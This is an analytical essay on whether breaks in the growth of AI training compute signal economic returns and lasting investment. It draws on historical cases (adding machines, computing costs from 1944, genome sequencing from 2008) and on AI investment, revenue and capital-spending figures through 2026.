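Such cases can show what causes a break, who was paying at the time and whether anyone had yet made money. They aren't evidence of how often breaks happen or how often profits follow, because people select these series for their breaks. A list of famous breaks leaves out important technologies that improved more slowly. For example, William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) calculates that the price of electricity fell by only about 6 per cent a year relative to wages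 in the half-century after its introduction. The price of computing power later fell about eight times as fast on a log scale. To estimate a base rate, researchers would have to choose technologies before looking at their histories and run the same search for breaks on each one.

A break in a technology's cost also differs from a break in how much of it people use. As with training compute, the quantity can grow because each unit gets cheaper or because people spend more, so a break in cost alone is not evidence that spending changed.

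### Adding machines in the 1890s

Production of calculating machines began to grow faster long before the famous break in the cost of calculation. By Nordhaus's estimates, manufacturers built 370 machines in the 1870s, 821 in the 1880s, 6,700 in the 1890s and 120,000 in the 1900s. Production grew by about 8 per cent a year between the 1860s and the 1880s, and by about 26 per cent a year from then until the 1910s. Nordhaus dates the change to the 1890s by inspection, and decade totals don't allow much more precision.

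Two American inventors, Dorr Felt and William Burroughs, designed practical keyboard adding machines in 1884 and 1885, drawing partly on typewriter engineering. Offices needed faster bookkeeping. In a comparison that Burroughs's company published in 1909, a clerk with one of its machines added a column of figures six times as fast as a clerk without one.

Earlier machines had sold poorly. The arithmometer, a French design patented in 1820, had sold about 500 units by 1865, and Nordhaus thinks the business probably lost money. The new machines sold to offices that wanted to save on clerks' wages, so commercial demand began at the same time as the break.

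The cost of a given amount of calculation fell by only about 1 per cent a year between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939. If these rough figures are right, nearly all the growth in the amount of calculation came from higher spending. In that respect, the speed-up in AI training around 2010 is more like the 1890s than the birth of the computer.

### The cost of computing from 1944

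Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices and methods, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. He calculated the cost of a unit from each machine's price and running costs, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year.

He then fitted a line with kinks at fixed ten-year intervals from 1945. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which the table converts:

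| Period | Fall in cost per year | Slope (orders of magnitude a year) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01× | 0.00 | over 100 years |
| 1945 to 1955 | 1.57× | 0.20 | 18 months |
| 1955 to 1965 | 1.53× | 0.18 | 20 months |
| 1965 to 1975 | 1.44× | 0.16 | 23 months |
| 1975 to 1985 | 1.24× | 0.09 | 39 months |
| 1985 to 1995 | 2.10× | 0.32 | 11 months |
| 1995 to 2006 | 1.84× | 0.26 | 14 months |

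The slope before 1945 is smaller than its standard error, so the cost may not have fallen at all. The change in slope in 1945 is almost seven times its standard error. Nordhaus also ran a Chow test to date the break and found that 1944 fitted best. The data could not clearly separate 1944 from the years around it, which is normal for a kink.

The average improvement since 1945, about 1.57 times a year, is close to the 1.51 implied by MIT FutureTech's comparison of ENIAC and Titan. It is also slightly faster than training compute grew before 2010, which supports the view that spending per training run hardly grew in those years.

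Nordhaus changed how he measured performance at almost the same date as the break. He used addition time for machines up to about 1944, and broader measures that include multiplication and memory for later ones. Such a change can create a false break, but addition time alone gives nearly the same growth from 1900 to 1978. The early data are also limited, since only 12 of the technologies from before 1940 have price and performance figures that Nordhaus considers reasonably reliable, and estimates for a single early machine can differ by a factor of three. Errors of that size can't explain the roughly 90-fold fall in cost between 1945 and 1955.

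The technical cause of the break was the move from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. Vacuum tubes switched much faster than gears or relays, and a stored program let one machine do many kinds of work.

At first these machines were fast rather than cheap. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as powerful as the median for 1900 to 1939, but a unit of its computing power cost only 3.6 times less. The big saving came in the 1950s, when the cost fell another 34-fold. (His table prints the 1950s figure as $76.40 per million units, which would be an increase. The growth rates in the next table imply $0.76.)

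A buyer in the 1940s was therefore paying mainly for speed, and the armed forces needed it most urgently. *Military Roots*, a chapter of *Creating the Computer*, gives an example from codebreaking. In early 1942, the German Navy modified its Enigma cipher machines so that they had 26 times as many possible keys. Work that had taken British codebreakers a day now took a month, and Britain became willing to pay for experiments with electronics.

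### Who paid for the first computers

Before World War II, companies such as Burroughs and IBM made and sold calculating equipment at a profit, although the US Army and Navy already funded some research. After the war, the government paid for most of the new technology. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) estimates that the government provided roughly three-quarters of all funding for computing between 1945 and 1960.

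*Military Roots* estimates that the US government was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on computer research and development by 1950. The estimate starts from the $1.5 million to $2 million annual budget of Whirlwind, a computer project at MIT. Whirlwind's leader, Jay Forrester, believed that Engineering Research Associates, a Navy contractor, had about three times as much. The estimate also assumes that the two together received between a third and a half of all military funding for computers. The result is plausible but could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

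Private investors mostly stayed away from computers, and military officials failed to interest established companies and investment bankers in them. IBM's punched-card machines were very profitable, and its managers saw no commercial market for computers. The company built its first true electronic computer, the 701, only after its staff had surveyed the government's needs during the Korean War. By 1954 it had made 19, which it rented out for $20,000 a month each. All 19 would have brought in about $4.6 million a year.

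Larger sales began with the IBM 650, announced in 1953. IBM sold more than a thousand, but it had decided to make the machine partly because its Washington office promised to place fifty with government users. Significant commercial sales came about ten years after the break in cost, and public money supported computing for most of that time.

### Cheaper computing and higher spending

Nordhaus estimates that computing power per hour worked in the United States grew from about one unit around 1950 to about 10¹² units in 2005. In his regression, the cost of a unit fell by about 11 orders of magnitude over the same period, so higher spending accounts for only about one of the 12 orders of magnitude of growth. Since 2010, by contrast, higher spending has driven most of the growth in AI training compute.

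Investment figures also suggest that spending did not surge when costs began to fall, although the fall in costs was one of the sharpest breaks in the history of technology. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 per cent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000. In 1900, the share of calculating machines appears to have been about a twentieth of the 1945 figure. The share grew by about 7 per cent a year before 1945 and about 6 per cent a year afterwards. Nordhaus calls the data for 1900 fragmentary, and shorter booms could have occurred between the three dates.

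The small share also limited the effect of faster progress on the whole economy. By Nordhaus's reasoning, an equally fast improvement in computing would have added at most a tenth as much to economic welfare in 1945 as in 2000.

### A less certain break around 1985

The table of computing costs shows a second acceleration around 1985, when the improvement rose from a factor of 1.24 a year to 2.10. On a log scale, this is a larger change than the one in 1945. The date is only approximate because Nordhaus chose the break points in advance. He doesn't identify a cause, but he notes that progress in the three decades before he wrote came from improving one basic design, with processors descended from Intel's 4004 of 1971.

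This break depends more on how one measures computing. From 1984, Nordhaus's data include benchmark programs, which test a computer on a set of tasks, and different benchmarks can give different growth rates. For the same 30 machines over 11 months, performance per dollar rose at a logarithmic rate of 38 per cent a year on one benchmark and 24 per cent on another.

Official US statistics show no acceleration. The government's price index for computers and peripherals fell by 18.7 per cent a year from 1969 to 2004 and by 17.8 per cent a year from 1990 to 2004. (Nordhaus's text gives 23 per cent for the longer period, which would make the later years look even slower.) Nordhaus objects that these indexes track the components of a computer rather than its performance. Computers also contain more and more parts that do no computing. A Dell computer that sold for $809 in late 2005, for example,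 contained a processor priced at $218.

Computers were well established as a profitable business by the 1980s. IBM had shipped more than 12,000 of its 1401, a model from the late 1950s. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s, about 35 per cent in 1963, and much less after the late 1960s. If the acceleration of the 1980s was real, it came roughly a quarter of a century after computers became profitable, whereas the break of 1944 came a decade before.

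### Genome sequencing from 2008

Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical letters, or bases, in an organism's DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, has tracked the cost at the laboratories it funds since 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the full series. The growth rates below compare the first and last figure in each period:

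| Period | Cost per human genome | Fall in cost per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 to Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.15 million | 1.53× | 20 months |
| Oct 2007 to Jan 2012 | $7.15 million to $7,666 | 5.0× | 5 months |
| Jan 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 to $562 | 1.29× | 33 months |

NHGRI dates the break to January 2008 by inspecting its chart, where the cost of DNA sequencing suddenly falls below a line showing Moore's law. It needed no statistical test because it knows that its figures switch to a new generation of sequencing machines that month. The older method, Sanger sequencing, read 500 to 600 bases at a time. The new machines read shorter fragments, mostly 75 to 150 bases, but they read vast numbers of them in parallel.

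The break on the chart looks sharp partly because of how NHGRI compiled the data. NHGRI often collected data on new machines before laboratories put them into routine production, but it excluded these machines from the cost curve until 2008. The change in the laboratories was probably more gradual.

The size of the drop also depends on the product. Short fragments are harder to fit together, so laboratories have to read each part of the genome more often. The number of readings is called the coverage, and NHGRI calculates

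cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage.

To estimate the cost of sequencing a genome, the National Human Genome Research Institute assumed that each base was read an average of 6 times with Sanger sequencing, 10 times in January 2008 and 30 times from April 2008. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a million bases fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15, but the estimated cost of a genome fell only fivefold because the assumed number of reads rose from 6 to 30.

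The figures from before January 2008 refer to bases with an error rate of at most 1 per cent, while each maker of the new machines had its own measure of quality. The later figures also assume that scientists already have a reference genome to guide them, which makes the job easier. These differences make the comparison less exact, but they are far too small to explain a 930-fold fall in just over four years.

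### A fast decline that did not last

After January 2012 the cost of a genome fell more slowly than it had before 2008. The break therefore looks more like a jump spread over four years than a lasting change in the rate of progress. If the trend of 2001 to 2007 had continued, a genome would have cost about $1.2 million in January 2012, roughly 150 times the actual figure. By May 2022, the old trend would have reached about $14,400, only 26 times the actual figure. (The genome costs that Wetterstrand and LoTempio print for 2016 onwards appear to be about nine months out of step with their costs per million bases, but this hardly affects the trend.)

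A forecaster who extended the trend of 2007 to 2012 would have expected sequencing a genome to cost less than a tenth of a cent by 2022. The decline had been fast and fairly steady for four years and had a known technical cause, but it was still a very poor guide to the following decade.

Even the slower decline was uneven. The cost stayed between about $4,000 and $6,600 from April 2012 to April 2015, then fell by two-thirds in one quarter, when laboratories began to use a new high-volume system from the manufacturer Illumina. By 2013, NHGRI had stopped tracking two competing types of machine because Illumina's dominated production. NHGRI's cost figures include what laboratories pay for machines and chemicals, so weak competition may have kept the measured cost flat for a time even if the technology was improving.

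### What sequencing cost its main public funder

NHGRI's sequencing budget moved in the opposite direction to what the cost curve might suggest. It rose from $23.3 million in 1996 to a peak of $199.3 million in 2002, near the end of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to produce the first full human sequence. It then fell to about $124 million by 2007, $86 million by 2012 and $60 million by 2020, without adjusting for inflation.

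The whole 2007 budget would have bought about 17 human genomes at October 2007 costs, and the whole 2012 budget about 11,000 at January 2012 costs. These are upper limits, because the budget also paid for work that the cost curve excludes. The amount of sequencing this funder could buy rose about 650-fold while its spending fell by almost a third. Other funders and private companies may well have spent more as prices fell.

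Public money also helped cause the break. In 2004, NHGRI launched programmes to develop cheaper methods, aiming to sequence a genome for $100,000 and eventually for $1,000. The cost curve fell below the first target in late 2009 and the second in 2019. The curve leaves out spending on technology development, so it doesn't include the cost of these programmes.

Commercial companies made the new machines, and NHGRI's laboratories were among their customers. NHGRI's budget covers only one public customer's spending, so it doesn't show whether the manufacturers were already profitable before 2008 or became profitable only after cheaper sequencing brought in more buyers.

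## Whether a break signals economic returns and lasting investment

A break in training compute would be a useful economic indicator if it marked the point at which AI began to attract money because it earned money. The argument for reading it that way has three steps:

1. While a technology brings no returns, spending on it stays roughly flat, so the computing it uses grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper.
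2. If its computing grows faster than that, somebody's budget is rising.
3. Budgets rise because investors expect returns.

AI's history roughly fits this, because spending per training run was nearly flat until about 2010 and has risen steeply since then. But even if every step holds, the argument shows only that somebody expected returns, not that the returns will arrive or the investment will last.

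### Where each step can fail

Spending on a technology that earns nothing can rise for years if its funders aren't seeking a profit, as when the US government paid for most early computing. Flat spending is also ambiguous. OpenAI thinks the trend in training compute probably reflects both how much researchers were willing to spend and how much computing their projects could use. If researchers couldn't use a bigger machine, flat spending isn't evidence about returns.

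A training run can also grow without a bigger budget. A laboratory can replace several small runs with one large one, or use chips it bought for something else. According to OpenAI, most neural-network computing in 2018 still went into running finished models, so companies could move some of those chips to training. Switching to a cheaper kind of chip also allows a larger run on the same budget, but only once.

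Budgets can rise for reasons other than new revenue, such as publicity, scientific curiosity or defending an existing business. Google has added AI to its search engine to keep up with chatbots, but The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that the feature has made search less profitable. The spending may still make sense if Google would otherwise lose users.

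### Little money at stake in 2010

We can learn little about investors from the speed-up of 2010 to 2012 because it involved so little money. The computing for a run on the 2010 trend line cost about three cents, and AlexNet's cost about $56, nearly 2,000 times as much. A university group could afford $56 without persuading any investor. If spending then rose 3.1 times a year, as MIT FutureTech's figures imply, a project that began at AlexNet's cost would have reached $1,000 in 2015 and $1 million in 2021. The largest projects reached $1 million sooner, since even the lowest estimate for the 2017 project AlphaGo Zero is $1.5 million.

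Companies saw commercial promise in deep learning. Google put a neural-network speech recogniser on Android phones in 2012, bought the start-up Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two students in March 2013, and bought DeepMind in January 2014. But training compute had probably left its old trend by 2011, so the two purchases came two to three years after the break. They are also evidence of expected rather than actual returns, because Google was paying for researchers and ideas, not existing sales.

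Actual returns from those years are hard to trace because large companies did not report revenue from deep learning separately. Any revenue gained from a better speech recogniser or better-targeted advertising was included in the revenue of the whole product.

Companies had clearer commercial reasons for building some but not all of the much larger models that appeared around 2016. Google built its translation system GNMT for a service with many users, whereas AlphaGo was not tied to a commercial product. Sevilla and colleagues say only that large corporations' bigger training budgets "presumably" let them break the earlier trend. OpenAI's remark about finished models suggests that companies had found plenty of uses for neural networks by 2018, but it doesn't show when those uses became profitable.

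### Corporate investment and AI winters

The main series on corporate AI investment, from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, begins in 2013, too late to test whether money arrived before the speed-up. Quartz gives the 2022 total and compares it with 2021 and 2013. Jain's *Billions Pour In as Investment in AI Hits New Highs* gives the 2024 total, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026* gives the 2025 total.

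| Year | Corporate AI investment | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about $15 billion | |
| 2021 | about $275 billion | 1.4× |
| 2022 | $189.6 billion | 0.7× |
| 2024 | $252.3 billion | 1.2× |
| 2025 | $581.7 billion | 2.3× |

(The figures for 2013 and 2021 follow from the comparisons in Quartz. The table combines three editions of the AI Index, so small differences between years may not be real.)

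The series measures deals, including mergers, minority stakes and share offerings. The largest in 2022 was Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of the speech-recognition company Nuance. It made up about a tenth of that year's total, but the purchase price did not fund training runs. Our World in Data's version, *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), excludes publicly traded companies and firms' internal spending on research and infrastructure, so it does not include Google's budget for AlphaGo.

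Investment fell by almost a third in 2022, yet researchers have found no matching break in training compute. The compute used to train the largest models kept growing by a factor of four to five a year.

OpenAI found a similar mismatch in earlier decades. Its chart of training compute shows almost no trace of the booms and "AI winters" in the usual history of AI funding. The winters were periods, such as the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, when funders lost interest.

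But the chart has so few early systems, and their estimates are so rough, that only an enormous effect would be visible. If an AI winter had halved spending per run for five years, training compute would have dropped by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. Much of the money in the 1980s boom also went into expert systems, which follow hand-written rules and need no training run. The finding is good evidence that money can flow into AI without causing a lasting break in training compute, but weak evidence that funding had no effect on it.

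### Revenue after 2022

AI models began to earn large and clearly identifiable revenue only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Epoch AI, chatbots gained hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue, which set off a boom in investment, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Sales growth then settled at about 70 per cent a year. This is the clearest case in AI of returns and investment rising together, and it produced a break in chip sales but no known break in training compute.

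Much of the new hardware went to other work. Epoch AI roughly estimates that at the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing, counting all their uses, including serving customers.

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly revenue can grow once products sell. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the filing's figures up to June 2026. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the operating loss for the same quarter.

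| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $13.44 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | $7.72 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $1.76 |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | $0.04 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million | $0.03 |

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that involved no cash. Investors held notes convertible into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did, so higher expected returns increased the reported loss.

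OpenAI has lost more than Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, based on audited accounts that a journalist made public. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS. The two companies' revenue is not strictly comparable because they have historically calculated it differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

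Neither company made an operating profit in any of these periods. The closest either came was in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic was profitable on its own adjusted measure. If we count only profits, returns for the leading independent developers had barely begun 16 years after training compute started growing faster.

Cloud companies have earned more. Sales at Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, rose 48 per cent to $33.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Google's cloud business more than tripled its operating income. But some of that money comes from AI developers, who pay partly with investors' money. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google, both among its largest shareholders. These sales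 count as returns for the cloud companies now, but they will last only if the developers' customers eventually cover the cost.

### Spending that rests on expectations

Capital spending by the large technology companies is much larger than the revenue of the two leading AI developers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion that quarter, roughly an eighth as much. The comparison is rough, because data centres last for years and also serve other businesses, but it suggests most of the spending depends on revenue that companies expect but don't yet have.

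Investors' expectations can change within weeks. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The listing two weeks later still raised more than any before it, and the shares closed 17 per cent above their offer price.

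In early December, The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its plan and no higher than in September. Reuters could not verify the report. A slowdown in training compute could take years to detect, so the compute record can't track changes like this. The record would be more useful for a period like 2010 to 2012, when there were no such share prices or revenue figures, but the sums were then too small to involve investors.

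### Prestige projects and the 2018 slowdown

AlphaGo and its successors raised the record for training compute without bringing in sales. DeepMind may have hoped to use the methods commercially later, and the publicity had some value to Google. These are returns in a loose sense, but if any benefit counts as a return, then all spending signals expected returns and no evidence could disprove the argument.

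The largest rise in AI revenue and investment so far came after growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018. This is a more serious problem for treating breaks as signals of returns, because if a speed-up means that investors have begun to expect returns, a slowdown should mean that they expect less.

Compute still grew about 4.2 times a year after the slowdown, far faster than hardware improved, so budgets were still rising. This could support the argument, but it changes the indicator from the break itself to the gap between growth in compute and progress in hardware. A break then matters only if it opens or closes that gap. The change in 2018 did neither, and the speed-up of 2010 to 2012 is the only break in the record that clearly opened it.

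### Other explanations for the breaks

Technical obstacles may explain the dates of the breaks better than money does. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1 to 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 chips, each rated at 5 to 10 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Between the geometric midpoints of these ranges, the number of chips rose 11-fold and the speed of each chip fivefold, so total computing power rose 56-fold.

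Engineers then had little reason to use more chips, because dividing the training data among them brought diminishing returns. From 2016 they got round this by using much larger batches (the examples a network processes before each adjustment of its parameters) and methods such as architecture search, in which a program trains many different network designs. Faster connections between chips also helped. This fits the appearance of much larger models around 2016, including some that were not commercial products.

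Somebody still had to pay for the chips. Engineering may have determined when spending could rise, while expected benefits determined whether it did.

Researchers also had growing evidence that scale improves results. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many existing areas. Someone who wants a record score has reason to pay for a larger run even if no product will follow. MIT FutureTech suggests that earlier researchers would have achieved impressive results sooner with more computing power, and that these results would have attracted new researchers, practical uses and investment. If so, a break helps cause later returns, whether or not investors expected them.

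Epoch AI suggests that a backlog of affordable computing may explain the 2018 slowdown. If so, training compute grew in the preceding years partly because developers made fuller use of existing chips, and that growth would overstate how fast their budgets were rising.

Hardware may also have become cheap enough. MIT FutureTech argues that decades of steady progress brought AI to the point where investment "could close the last mile". Falling costs can produce a break without any change in expectations. Suppose a sponsor has always thought a working image-recognition system worth $10,000, and the cost of training one halves every two years. The sponsor spends nothing while the cost is $80,000, $40,000 or $20,000, then spends $10,000 once the cost falls to that level.

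This explains why budgets did not take off in the 1970s, when no affordable machine could have trained a useful deep network. It explains the exact date less well. Hardware prices fell smoothly through the 2000s, so the threshold could have come several years earlier or later, depending on what researchers knew how to do with the machines.

The events of 2023 somewhat favour the technical explanations. If expected revenue determined how fast training compute grew, growth should have sped up when ChatGPT's success became clear, but there is no sign that it did. However, a limited supply of chips may have prevented a speed-up.

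### The cases compared

The table compares AI's breaks with those of other technologies. It also includes two cases in which the flow of money changed but training compute showed no known break.

| Case | What changed | When returns came | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI winters and booms before 2010 | Funding rose and fell, with no visible break in compute | Unclear | Compute kept growing slowly |
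| AI training, 2010 to 2012 | Compute growth sped up | Expected by 2013 or 2014, with large product revenue after 2022 | Fast growth continued |
| Largest AI models, around 2016 | Compute jumped | Commercial use by 2018, but no sales from Go | Large models remained, though a separate trend is doubtful |
| Frontier AI models, around 2018 | Compute growth slowed | Large product revenue after 2022 | Compute and spending kept rising |
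| Largest language models, 2020 | Compute growth slowed after they caught up | Mostly after 2022 | Compute grew about fivefold a year |
| AI chips, 2023 | Sales surged, with no known break in training compute | At about the same time | Spending was still rising in late 2026 |
| Adding machines, 1890s | Production growth sped up | At about the same time | Fast growth lasted until at least the 1910s |
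| Computers, 1944 | Cost began to fall quickly | Large commercial sales about ten years later | Cost was still falling quickly in 2006 |
| Computers, about 1985 (doubtful) | Cost fell faster | About 25 years earlier | The faster fall lasted until at least 2006 |
| Genome sequencing, 2008 | Cost fell much faster | Unclear | The fast fall ended in 2012, and the main public funder's budget shrank |

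Economic returns came decades before one of these breaks, at about the same time as another, and ten years or more after others. Nothing in the breaks distinguishes these cases. For the first few years, the speed-up in computing around 1944 looked much like the one in DNA sequencing around 2008, but only the computing speed-up lasted.

How strongly a break suggests future returns also depends on how often breaks occur in technologies that never earn any. Suppose 60 per cent of technologies that eventually earn returns show a break, and 30 per cent of those that never do. A break then doubles the odds of success. For a technology with a one-in-five chance, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, which is a one-in-three chance. Neither percentage comes from data, and they can't be estimated from the famous cases in the table.

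### How long investment can last

A break shows only that growth has changed, not whether investment will last. That depends on whether later returns cover rising costs. MIT FutureTech describes three possible outcomes, depending on how much more compute transformative AI would require. It defines transformative AI as AI that brings about dramatic and sustained economic growth.

If a few more orders of magnitude of compute are enough, developers can reach that scale with short-term spending from investors who are willing to wait for returns. The resulting economic growth could then pay for even larger training runs.

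In a slower scenario, transformative AI doesn't arrive soon, but better models still bring in enough revenue to support fairly rapid investment. Spending then has to grow at the pace of returns. If spending grew by 30 per cent a year and hardware improved 1.4-fold a year, training compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with four- to fivefold recently.

The last possibility is that the next breakthrough requires many orders of magnitude more compute and larger models don't earn back their cost. Spending would stop growing, and training compute would again grow only as fast as hardware improves. The growth since 2010 would then be a fast period between two slower ones.

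The break around 2010 is consistent with all three futures, so it can't show that investment will last. MIT FutureTech extrapolates that spending on training would exceed world output by 2040 if it continued to grow at its current rate, so the present trend has to end unless the economy changes.

MIT FutureTech doesn't give the growth rate it used, but a rough check produces similar dates. It estimates that training a current model costs $105 million, and its comparison with 1946 implies a world output of about $130 trillion. If spending grew 3.1 times a year, it would pass that level in late 2038. At the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found, it would take until 2042. A tenfold error in the starting cost would move either date by only two to three years. Spending would reach 1 per cent of world output four or five years before it reached 100 per cent, so investors would have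 to decide much sooner whether to continue.

Total AI investment is already close to that level. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, and says this spending takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in their computing power would require capital spending to more than double every year. Even if it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 6 per cent of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

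Companies are already borrowing to keep up. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in.

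Revenue is still growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to keep up with training costs. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in that quarter, which would multiply it by 4.7 over a year, but this was down from more than 140 per cent in the quarter before. Training is only one of these companies' costs, so revenue doesn't have to grow at exactly the same rate. But a company whose training costs keep growing faster than its revenue will eventually need outside money or have to slow the growth of its training spending.

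Investment can also continue after expectations fall. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six suppliers over a decade, and much of that is payable even if Anthropic doesn't use the computing. Conversely, spending can fall for reasons other than lower expected returns. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

Training compute would respond more slowly still, because chips last for several years. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has just tripled in a year. Companies then hold their yearly spending on chips flat, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. If no chips wear out, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. Training compute could therefore keep growing faster than computing per dollar for at least three years after spending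 on chips stops rising.
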